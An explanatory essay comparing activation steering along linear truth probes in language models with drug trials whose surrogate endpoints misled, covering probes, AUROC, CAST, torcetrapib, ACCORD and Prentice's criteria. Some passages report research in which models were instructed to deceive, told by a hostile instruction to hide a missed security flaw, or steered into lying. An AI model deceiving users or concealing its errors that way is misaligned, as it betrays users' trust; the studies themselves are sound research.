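# Steering language models toward probe directions: what failed surrogate endpoints in medicine say about when to trust it

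## How can a property be read inside a language model, and how is the model pushed toward it?

Steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, a researcher adds a vector to the numbers it computes internally, which can shift the output toward a warmer tone, for example, or more truthful answers. The vector often comes from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell from those same numbers whether a text has some property, such as being true. Researchers who steer with a truth probe use its output as a stand-in for truth. Drug trials use similar stand-ins called surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as blood pressure, that a trial reports in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. Some drugs have improved the measurement without helping the patients, and steering toward a probe similarly risks raising the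 probe's output without making the answers truer.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and produces one new token at a time. The text passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each token, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state, h. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the layers have added so far.

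A single number in the list need not mean anything. Researchers look instead for directions, that is, weighted combinations of all the numbers, along which texts with a property separate from texts without it. To find one, they collect labelled examples, run them through the model and save the hidden states at one layer. They then fit a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

score = w·h + b

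comes out high for examples with the property and low for the rest. (The product w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results.) The usual fitting method, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1 and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can. The result is a linear probe, and w is the probe direction. The language model itself stays as it was.

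*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing to work in neuroscience, where researchers train similar classifiers on brain scans to identify what a person is seeing or thinking about. A scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point, whereas a probe uses the model's exact activations. The same source describes a truth probe by Bürger and colleagues that used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. After some intermediate processing, it distinguished unambiguous true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

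What a probe can detect depends on what its labels record. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe on 306 true facts. Each fact appeared in two transcripts, one opening with an instruction to be honest and the other with an instruction to be deceptive. Both transcripts then gave the fact with its last five words cut off ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"), and the probe used only the hidden states over that fragment. Its labels therefore record whether the assistant was instructed to deceive. A probe trained on true and false sentences has different labels, so the two probes' directions may not coincide.

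Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC on examples they held back from training. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers don't have to choose a cutoff for what counts as "true".

A second way to get a direction, the mean difference, requires no fitting. It is the average hidden state of the examples with the property minus the average hidden state of the examples without it. It points from the centre of the group without the property to the centre of the group with it, and does not depend on how widely each group spreads.

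Suppose a model had hidden states of only two numbers. Two true sentences give (2, 3) and (4, 1), and two false ones give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so the mean difference is (2, 1). If we also use this as the probe direction and set b to −5.5, a score of zero falls halfway between the averages. The true sentences then score 1.5 and 3.5 and the false ones −4.5 and −0.5, so the probe separates them perfectly. On four new sentences, the true ones score 1.5 and −1.5 and the false ones −2.5 and 0.5. There are four ways to pair a new true sentence with a new false one, and the true sentence scores higher in three of them, so the probe's AUROC on new material is 0.75.

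### Steering

To steer a model, the researcher first picks a layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives one reason to avoid early layers. It finds that truth probes there mostly detect whether a sentence contains a negation, and that a stable truth direction appears only in the middle layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which steers a model toward and away from a divergent mode of response, makes the edit at layer 40 so that half the network remains to process it. Researchers often choose a layer by trying several on validation data.

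Next comes the vector v. Both directions described above are in use. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes the mean difference and the weights of a trained probe as alternative recipes, and needs only 50 positive and 50 negative texts to compute either. Then, as the model processes each token, the researcher replaces the hidden state at the chosen layer with

h' = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers carry on from h'. They turn it into probabilities for the next token, the model emits one, and the same addition happens again at the next position. Some experimenters steer every token including the user's prompt, others only the tokens of the reply. The weights never change, and setting α to zero gives back the original model, which makes a convenient control.

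The number α is the steering strength, which corresponds to a dose in medicine. Its units vary between studies, so a strength of 5 in one paper may be a gentler push than a strength of 1 in another. Bajwa and Poesio scale each vector so that α = 1 moves the average example without the behaviour onto the average example with it, and they try strengths from −2 to 2. Sadeghi and Becker make the push proportional to the length of the hidden state.

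In the two-number model, steering with v = (2, 1) and α = 1 does this to the four new sentences:

| Sentence | h | Score | h + v | Score after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | 1.5 | (5, 2) | 6.5 |
| True | (1, 2) | −1.5 | (3, 3) | 3.5 |
| False | (1, 1) | −2.5 | (3, 2) | 2.5 |
| False | (2, 2) | 0.5 | (4, 3) | 5.5 |

Every score rises by 5, which puts all four sentences on the "true" side of zero, although the false ones are still false. Three of the four steered states also score at least as high as any state in the training data, so they lie at or beyond the edge of the data used to train the probe.

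Steering is useful because the later layers of a real model respond to the shift. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) gives one example. Asked to judge a statement, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered FALSE with probability 1.00. After the researchers added a truthfulness direction, it answered TRUE with probability 0.94, so the direction clearly affects the verdict. But a fixed vector contains no information about the statement being judged, and *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the vector's effect depends on the hidden state it is added to and on how the rest of the network processes the sum.

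### Where the method came from

Alain and Bengio used linear probes on image-recognition networks before today's language models existed, and by 2023 Azaria and Mitchell had trained classifiers on a language model's hidden states to predict whether a statement was true. Both methods needed labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, because people may not always be able to check a capable model's answers.

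Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a yes-no question and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" state from all the "No" versions, so that the answer word alone does not separate them. A probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises two penalties:

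consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first penalty pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could meet this condition by giving 0.5 for every statement. The second penalty discourages that, because it is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. The procedure uses no labels for which statements are true, and it does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so for the evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

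The probe's accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall, which suggested that the method had found something like knowledge. The misleading prompts mostly had little effect on the other models. Burns and colleagues concluded that "an external source of ground truth may not actually be necessary". Later critics have questioned whether the direction the method finds is truth.

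*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Li and colleagues, used probes to choose where to change a model's activations. It works on attention heads, the components within each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. LLaMA-7B, its main test model, has 1,024 of them. Li and colleagues trained a separate truth probe on each head's output and selected the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate on validation data. During generation, they shifted each selected head's output along a truthful direction by 15 times the usual standard deviation of that output. The mean difference worked best of the directions they tried.

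The test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Steering raised the score of Alpaca, a lightly tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract reports this score as truthfulness, but it is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. Informativeness matters because a model can avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer, and the steered models did reply "I have no comment" more often. With steering, Vicuna, another LLaMA derivative, gave truthful answers 88.6% of the time but reached only 74.0% on the combined score. Stronger steering made the models more truthful but less helpful, so someone had to choose how to balance the two.

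Later that year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave the wider programme its name in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into reading and control. To read a property, they show the model pairs of examples, take the differences between the hidden states, and find the direction along which those differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. Adding a direction for honesty made a model that was about to lie tell the truth, and subtracting it made an honest model claim that the world's highest mountain is in the United States.

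Their results on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA show that reading truthfulness inside a model can improve accuracy much more than steering the model toward it. LLaMA-2-Chat-7B scored 31.0% when its answer was the option it found most probable. Picking the option with the highest truthfulness reading scored between 55.0% and 58.9%, depending on which examples were used to find the direction. When the model was steered with a fixed reading vector and chose its answers as usual, it scored 34.1%. A more compute-intensive method, which calculates a new vector for every input, reached 47.9%. The reading and steering vectors came from different data, so the comparison is loose, but steering with a fixed vector achieved only a small part of the gain that came from reading.

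These early results all come from models that are small and weak by the standards of 2026, and most of those models had little of the training that now teaches models to answer helpfully and accurately. Newer models start from much higher scores. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) re-implemented Inference-Time Intervention on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gave truthful and informative answers to 61.1% of the TruthfulQA questions before steering. On the 100 questions used to test steering, the best setting scored 56%, against 58% for the unsteered model. That difference is well within noise for 100 questions, and Sun does not claim a faithful replication, so a better-tuned version might still help. But the result does mean we can't assume that steering would double a current model's score as it did Alpaca's.

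Researchers have still steered larger models toward probe directions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic-regression probe on honest and dishonest replies in 50 scenarios and used its weights as the steering vector for Llama-3.3-70B. In a typical scenario, the model has missed a security flaw in a code review, a hostile instruction tells it to deflect, and the affected user asks what happened. A second model scored each reply's honesty by comparing it with a record of what the assistant should have disclosed. At the best layers, steering raised honesty to roughly 62 to 77 on a 100-point scale. These scores are evidence about the behaviour itself, which a rise in the probe's own score could not have provided.

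### What a truth direction is supposed to be

Researchers who call a direction "truth" or "knowledge" are claiming more than that a classifier works on some dataset. They are claiming that the model computes, somewhere in its middle layers, whether a statement is true, that it stores the result along roughly the same line whatever the subject, and that this result can differ from what the model writes. Zou and colleagues speak of a "consistent internal concept of truthfulness" because directions from three different sets of examples performed about equally well. They also attribute much of the low score on TruthfulQA to dishonesty, meaning that the model answers against its own internal assessment. That conclusion holds only if the direction is the model's assessment, and good accuracy on a benchmark could have other explanations.

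They also distinguish a truthful model, which avoids asserting falsehoods, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes and may be wrong. A perfect reading of a model's beliefs would therefore help us judge its honesty, but would be a guide to the facts only where those beliefs are correct.

Treating the direction as ground truth means assuming, despite these doubts, that the higher-scoring of two answers is truer and that the model has become more truthful if steering raises the score. The first assumption is reasonable to the extent that the probe's AUROC is high, at least on texts like those in the test set. The second fails because the researcher changes the score directly. Adding αv to a hidden state raises the score at that layer by α(w·v) whether the text is true or false, as it did for all four sentences in the table.

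Huang (2026) makes the same distinction in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works. Probe results "concern readout", while claims about interventions are stronger because they concern what happens when the feature changes. Zou and colleagues had warned in 2023 that what works for reading may not work for control. Yet Sadeghi and Becker observe that researchers often reuse probe directions for steering. Researchers measure a probe's AUROC on unaltered hidden states, where its score correlates with the truth of the text. Steering raises the score directly, but this makes the text more truthful only if the later layers process the altered state in the right way, which the AUROC does not measure.

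## Which treatments improved a biomarker and then failed or harmed patients?

Several treatments have improved a measurement that predicts good health, but large trials then showed that patients taking them did no better or died more often. Doctors could use these measurements to identify patients at risk, much as a probe with a high AUROC picks out true statements in unaltered text. They went wrong when they assumed that a drug that improved the measurement would also help the patient.

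### Why trials use surrogates

*When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) defines the true outcome of a treatment as its effect on how a patient feels, functions or survives. Surrogates, such as a blood test or the size of a tumour on a scan, are usually quicker to measure.

When the true outcome is rare, measuring a biomarker instead can make a trial much smaller and shorter. Suppose 3% of patients die within a year and a new drug would reduce this to 2.25%. A trial needs about 7,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Now suppose the same drug corrects an abnormal heart rhythm in 75% of patients, and a placebo does so in 25%. A trial needs fewer than 20 patients per group to detect that difference, and it can finish in weeks. Shorter trials also save money. The Institute for Progress, a US think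 tank, estimates in *Proxy Praxis* (2025) that each extra year of a trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant full approval based on a surrogate known to predict benefit, as *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains. Since 1992, it has also been able to grant accelerated approval for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. After accelerated approval, the manufacturer must run a confirmatory trial to check that patients benefit.

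### Treatments that improved the surrogate

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats starting in the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. Hundreds of thousands of patients received these drugs each year, according to DeMets and colleagues. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats, a surrogate endpoint, saved lives. Its investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs suppressed.

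In the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs in the trial, had died after an average of ten months (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). For deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, the events the drugs were supposed to prevent, it was 3.6. Later accounts, including the one by DeMets and colleagues, often report a tripling of the death rate, which falls between these two figures. *Final report CAST study*, in the journal digest NEJM Clinician, gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, a ratio of 2.4.

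Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that recorded only these less serious events would have missed the harm. The investigators kept testing the third drug, moricizine, in a second trial. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, they stopped that trial early as well because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug.

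Torcetrapib seemed promising because it raises HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, by blocking a protein called CETP, and people with more HDL tend to have less heart disease. The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk. All of them took atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1% from its starting level, and LDL, the "bad" kind, had fallen by 24.9%. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than with atorvastatin alone, and the rate of death was 58% higher (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but NEJM Clinician reports that the trial ended after a median of 550 days.

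Sodium fluoride increased bone density, which is low in people with osteoporosis. Researchers gave 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo, and all of them took calcium. Over four years, fluoride raised median bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% at the neck of the thigh bone. The women on fluoride nevertheless had 163 new spinal fractures, against 136 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24 on placebo, which was very unlikely to be due to chance. The scan measured how much mineral the bone contained, but the new bone may have been weaker. Fluoride also slightly reduced density in the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly hard, compact bone.

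A follow-up by Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994), *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, suggests that higher spinal density predicted fewer spinal fractures only up to a point. They grouped the women's years of observation by spinal density. As density rose from 0.6 to 1.2 grams per square centimetre, spinal fractures fell to 24 per 100 person-years, but at 1.6 grams the rate was 52. Fractures were also more common where density had risen quickly, so Riggs and colleagues thought that a lower dose might help. These comparisons were not randomised, however. Haguenauer, Welch and Shea pooled the available trials in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (2000) and found no reduction in spinal fractures, and more fractures elsewhere at higher doses.

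Diabetes doctors use HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, to estimate a patient's average blood sugar over recent months. Patients with higher HbA1c have more heart attacks and strokes. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* describes the ACCORD trial, which tested whether bringing HbA1c close to normal would prevent them. The trial randomly assigned 10,251 patients with a median HbA1c of 8.1% to a target below 6.0% (the intensive group) or between 7.0% and 7.9% (the standard group). HbA1c fell to 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. The investigators ended the glucose part of the trial about two years early, as *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* recounts, after 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The intensive group did not have significantly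 fewer major cardiovascular events.

Other evidence makes ACCORD harder to interpret. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares it with ADVANCE, in which intensive treatment also brought the median HbA1c to 6.4%. Deaths rose by 22% in ACCORD but fell by 7% in ADVANCE, though the fall was not statistically significant. The ADVANCE patients had started from a lower HbA1c, and only 2.7% of those treated intensively had a severe episode of low blood sugar, against 16.2% in ACCORD. The results may have differed because of how far doctors had to lower HbA1c and how they did it. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a later re-analysis of ACCORD, reports lower mortality with intensive treatment after adjusting for patients who switched treatment. That estimate depends on a statistical model of the switching, whereas the count of 257 deaths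 against 203 comes directly from the randomised groups.

Hematocrit, the percentage of blood that consists of red cells, is perhaps the most direct example of a biomarker that predicted survival even though raising it did not help patients live longer. It is often low in people with end-stage kidney disease. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming described a trial in these patients in a talk published in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Researchers compared a standard dose of Epogen, a drug that stimulates red cell production, with a higher dose meant to bring hematocrit to normal. Within each group, patients whose hematocrit was 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points, which by that association should have reduced deaths by at least 25%. Deaths instead increased by 30%,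 probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots.

### A benefit that the surrogate missed

A surrogate can also make a good treatment look useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get severe infections because some of their white blood cells cannot make the reactive oxygen compounds that help kill bacteria. Laboratory work suggested that the protein interferon gamma could partly correct the defect. Fleming recalled that researchers had planned to use bacterial killing as the endpoint, partly to avoid giving half the children three placebo injections a week. They worried that this measure might mislead them, so they decided to count infections instead.

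*A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (1991) found that 14 of the 63 patients on interferon had a serious infection within a year, compared with 30 of the 65 on placebo. The interferon group had 20 serious infections in total, and the placebo group had 56. But the white blood cells' production of superoxide, one of the missing oxygen compounds, did not change significantly, and Fleming reported no effect on bacterial killing. If the researchers had relied on those laboratory measures, they would probably have abandoned a treatment that more than halved the number of serious infections. Fleming guessed that interferon might kill bacteria at a level the test could not detect, or help antibiotics enter cells.

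### Four causal routes to failure

In a 1996 paper, Fleming and David DeMets described four ways in which a treatment's effect on a surrogate endpoint can fail to match its effect on the patient. The table lists each one with the example that fits it best.

| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate off the causal path | The disease changes both the surrogate and the outcome, but the surrogate does not affect the outcome | Raising immune cell counts in pregnant women with HIV |
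| Other disease paths untouched | The disease does harm in several ways, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate | Clearing resistant bacteria from the gut but not the skin |
| Benefit bypasses the surrogate | The treatment helps in a way that the surrogate does not register | Interferon gamma |
| Unintended effects | The treatment also affects the outcome in ways unrelated to the disease | Encainide and flecainide, torcetrapib, high-dose Epogen; probably fluoride and ACCORD |

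The HIV example comes from Fleming's talk. Pregnant women with more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are much less likely to pass the virus to their babies. The drug interleukin-2 raises the count, but according to Fleming it does not affect transmission, because the cell count is not part of how transmission happens. The bacteria in the table are vancomycin-resistant enterococci, which can spread from the gut into the blood. Researchers wanted to use clearance from the gut as an endpoint because a trial that counted bloodstream infections would need more than 1,000 patients. Fleming objected that the bacteria also live on the skin, and that a level too low to detect may still be dangerous.

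Fleming attributed the deaths in CAST and the Epogen trial to unintended effects. The trials alone do not establish the mechanism, and the final CAST report called it unknown. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mm Hg, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) describes an analysis in which patients with larger increases died less often than those with smaller ones, which is evidence against blood pressure as the explanation. The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. Because torcetrapib changed many things at once, the trial also could not establish whether raising HDL protects the heart. If it does not, HDL was off the causal path as well.

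Fluoride appears to have added bone, which lowers fracture risk, while also making the skeleton more fragile, which raises it. Bone density reflected mainly the added bone. In ACCORD, the intensive treatment caused more severe episodes of low blood sugar and more weight gain, and neither shows up as a harm in HbA1c. It is uncertain whether either caused the extra deaths. There could be a separate reason why heart attacks and strokes did not fall significantly, since diabetes damages blood vessels in ways other than through high blood sugar.

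A treatment can improve a biomarker and still give patients little or no benefit if the biomarker is not on the causal path to the outcome, or if the disease also acts through paths the treatment doesn't affect. Only unintended effects can leave patients worse off than if they had taken nothing, and a better understanding of the disease doesn't reveal those effects because they come from the drug.

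### Surrogates that have held up

Fleming considers blood pressure one of the few validated surrogates. Many trials of blood pressure drugs recorded both the fall in pressure and what happened to the patients, and the size of the fall predicted the size of the benefit. Similar evidence supports using recurrence as a surrogate for survival after colon cancer surgery. A meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials found that chemotherapy improved survival roughly in proportion to how much it prevented or delayed recurrence. But Fleming also said that surrogates "tend to work best where you need them the least", and recurrence is an example. About half of the patients whose cancer has reached the lymph nodes have a recurrence and die within five years, so recurrence comes only shortly before the death it stands in for.

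His assessment of HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, was more qualified. He thought that keeping the virus undetectable for a year in people with a CD4 count below 150, who are already close to serious illness, was probably a reliable sign that a treatment prevents AIDS and death. He said it was a much more complicated question whether a lower viral load also predicts the long-term prognosis of someone newly infected.

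Even a validated surrogate may fail for the next drug. Fleming uses the history of cholesterol treatment as an example. A meta-analysis of 50 trials of early treatments, including diet and several drugs, found that they lowered LDL by about 10% without improving overall survival. Statins later lowered it by about 30%, and survival improved. By then, treatments with quite different mechanisms had seemed to support cholesterol as a surrogate for heart disease. Torcetrapib also improved cholesterol, but more patients died. DeMets and colleagues conclude that validation applies to a particular drug or class of drugs, and may not extend even to another drug in the same class.

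Bone density is now an accepted surrogate in this more limited sense, despite the fluoride trial. On 19 December 2025, the FDA qualified it as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials. The FDA's qualification programme requires evidence from many randomised trials that a treatment's effect on the biomarker predicts its effect on patients. Qualification took 12 years, even though the Institute for Progress describes bone density as an unusually favourable case because researchers had routinely measured it in decades of trials.

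### How often later trials confirm a surrogate result

Dramatic failures like CAST are memorable, so they are a poor guide to how often surrogates mislead. Accelerated approvals are a better guide, because each one comes with a promise to check whether the drug helps patients. The FDA granted 278 between 1992 and 2021, according to *Strengthening the FDAs Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a white paper from ICER, a US institute that assesses the value of drugs.

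*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024) followed 46 cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 19 had failed to improve survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, 20 had shown a benefit, and 7 did not yet have results. The FDA had nevertheless converted 63% of the 46 to regular approval, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024).

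The two rates differ partly because the FDA often accepts a surrogate in the confirmatory trial as well, as it did for 29 of the 48 conversions in the same study. This also helps explain why the FDA, in its own review of 93 cancer approvals from the programme's first 25 years, came to the more favourable conclusion that most of the drugs had eventually proved safe and effective. A drug that fails to improve survival in its confirmatory trial may still be useful, since the trial may have been too small or patients in the control group may have received the drug later. But the surrogate result alone was evidently weak evidence that patients would live longer or better.

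Some treatments given accelerated approval are checked late or never. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* notes that nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. By the end of August 2025, 31 cancer uses had lost their accelerated approval. The FDA had approved 23 of them on trials without a control group, and *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that withdrawal of those 23 took five years on average and ten in one case. On 30 September 2026, the FDA ended the accelerated approval of Zepzelca for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. Attobrah reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026) that the confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival.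 Zepzelca is still approved as maintenance treatment in combination with another drug.

Most surrogate-based cancer approvals do not carry this requirement. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of adult cancer drugs over two decades, in which most approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogates.

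Cancer researchers have also compared effects on the surrogate with effects on survival across trials. Tumour shrinkage seems a natural surrogate because patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer. DeMets and colleagues discuss a review of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. The correlation between a drug's effect on the proportion of patients whose tumours shrank and its effect on survival was 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.42 for progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grew or the patient died. The Institute for Progress points out that progression-free survival is highly predictive of survival in advanced colorectal cancer but not in breast cancer.

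Outside cancer, researchers have often not compared treatments' effects on a surrogate marker with their effects on patients. A 2024 systematic review cited by the Institute for Progress looked at 37 surrogate markers for chronic diseases and found no published meta-analysis of this relationship for 22 of them. Only 3 of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations.

### The cost of waiting

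Always insisting on the true outcome is also unsafe, because patients go without an effective drug while a trial proves that it works, and some of them die. The FDA created accelerated approval during the HIV/AIDS epidemic, when many patients would not have lived to see the results of a long survival trial. Even in the interferon trial, where the surrogate would have been misleading, patients on placebo went without a drug that worked, and nearly half of them had a serious infection.

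Slow trials also affect which drugs companies develop. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study of private investment in cancer research, which estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Companies have tended to favour cancers that kill quickly, because those trials end sooner. A good surrogate would encourage companies to work on early disease, where treatment might do more good.

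The argument for approving drugs based on surrogate endpoints is strongest for serious diseases without good treatments and for surrogates supported by evidence. It was much weaker for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. Several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the FDA's advisers resigned in protest, and the drug later left the market.

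Some researchers now want to use AI models' predictions as surrogates, which is close to how a probe is used. For example, a model might learn to predict heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and a trial could then compare its predictions before and after treatment. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026), Dean, Neufeld and colleagues note that the FDA has already accepted an AI-based reading of liver tissue for use in trials. They warn that even if a model predicts accurately, the treatment must also change the outcome through something the recording captures. Researchers cannot check this from the predictions alone. Where researchers have reason to doubt it, Dean and colleagues propose following a small number of treated patients until their true outcomes are known, then using the results to correct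 the estimate for everyone else.

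## What must be shown before a surrogate can replace the true outcome?

Many patients had already taken the drugs by the time trials showed that the surrogates were misleading. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have tried to specify what evidence is needed before relying on a surrogate. They write Z for the treatment (1 for the new drug, 0 for the comparison), S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome.

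### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the first formal definition. He called a measure S a surrogate for the true outcome T only if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. A trial that measured only S would then correctly show whether the treatment affects T, but not by how much.

To check whether a surrogate can replace the true outcome, researchers need conditions they can test in a trial that measured both. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) lists four. In the table, f(T | Z) means the distribution of the true outcome T among patients who received treatment Z.

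| Criterion | In words |
|---|---|
| f(S \| Z) ≠ f(S) | The treatment changes the surrogate |
| f(T \| Z) ≠ f(T) | The treatment changes the true outcome |
| f(T \| S) ≠ f(T) | The surrogate predicts the true outcome |
| f(T \| S, Z) = f(T \| S) | Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome |

Encainide and flecainide, the drugs that raised the death rate in CAST, would have met the first three criteria. They suppressed extra heartbeats, they changed the death rate, and extra heartbeats predict death. Those criteria don't require the death rate to change in the expected direction. The drugs fail the fourth because patients taking them died more often than their number of extra heartbeats would have predicted.

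The fourth criterion is hard to meet because S must account for everything the treatment does to T. Even a small toxic effect elsewhere in the body violates it, as does an extra benefit. Prentice gives the example of breast cancer screening, where a trial might count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. "Advanced" must be defined broadly enough that women outside the definition have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrowly enough that screened and unscreened women who meet it are equally likely to die.

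Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about whether many surrogates would qualify. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the intervention group had better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the control group, but not the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. Prentice suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to bring its full benefit and may never make up for the earlier damage. If so, a patient whose blood pressure has just fallen to a healthy level has a worse outlook than one whose blood pressure was always healthy, and the fourth criterion fails.

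Even a surrogate that captures the whole effect can mislead. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed the following data, in which we can read the outcome as death:

| Surrogate level | Patients without the drug | Patients with the drug | Share who die, with or without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| Middle | 300 | 100 | 50% |
| High | 150 | 250 | 80% |
| Total | 500 | 500 | |

The drug changes the surrogate, the surrogate predicts death, and patients at the same surrogate level die at the same rate with or without the drug. Yet 280 patients die in each group, because the drug moves people out of the middle level in both directions and the harm to some exactly offsets the benefit to others. Researchers who measured only the surrogate would find a large effect on it and might wrongly conclude that the drug changes the death rate. Prentice foresaw this and ruled it out by also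 assuming that effects on the surrogate do not cancel out. Such cancellation cannot happen when the surrogate has only two values, since a drug can then shift the balance between them in only one direction.

### The proportion of the effect explained

The fourth criterion is also hard to establish statistically, because researchers must prove that an effect is absent. Buyse and Molenberghs show this with a trial of interferon alpha in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys vision. The true outcome was losing at least three lines on a reading chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. Interferon harmed patients' sight, roughly doubling the odds of both the surrogate (odds ratio 2.01) and the true outcome (1.93). Patients who had lost at least two lines at six months had 19 times the odds of losing at least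 three by the end of the year.

When Buyse and Molenberghs adjusted for the surrogate, interferon's odds ratio for the outcome fell from 1.93 to 1.44 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.34). The surrogate therefore passes on a literal reading, even though an odds ratio of 1.44 is not trivial and an effect of that size can easily fail to reach significance in a trial of 190 patients. Almost any surrogate could pass in a small trial for the same reason.

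Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin had suggested in 1992 that researchers should instead estimate how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for. If β is the treatment's effect on T, and β_S is its effect on T after adjusting for S, the proportion explained is

PE = (β − β_S) / β

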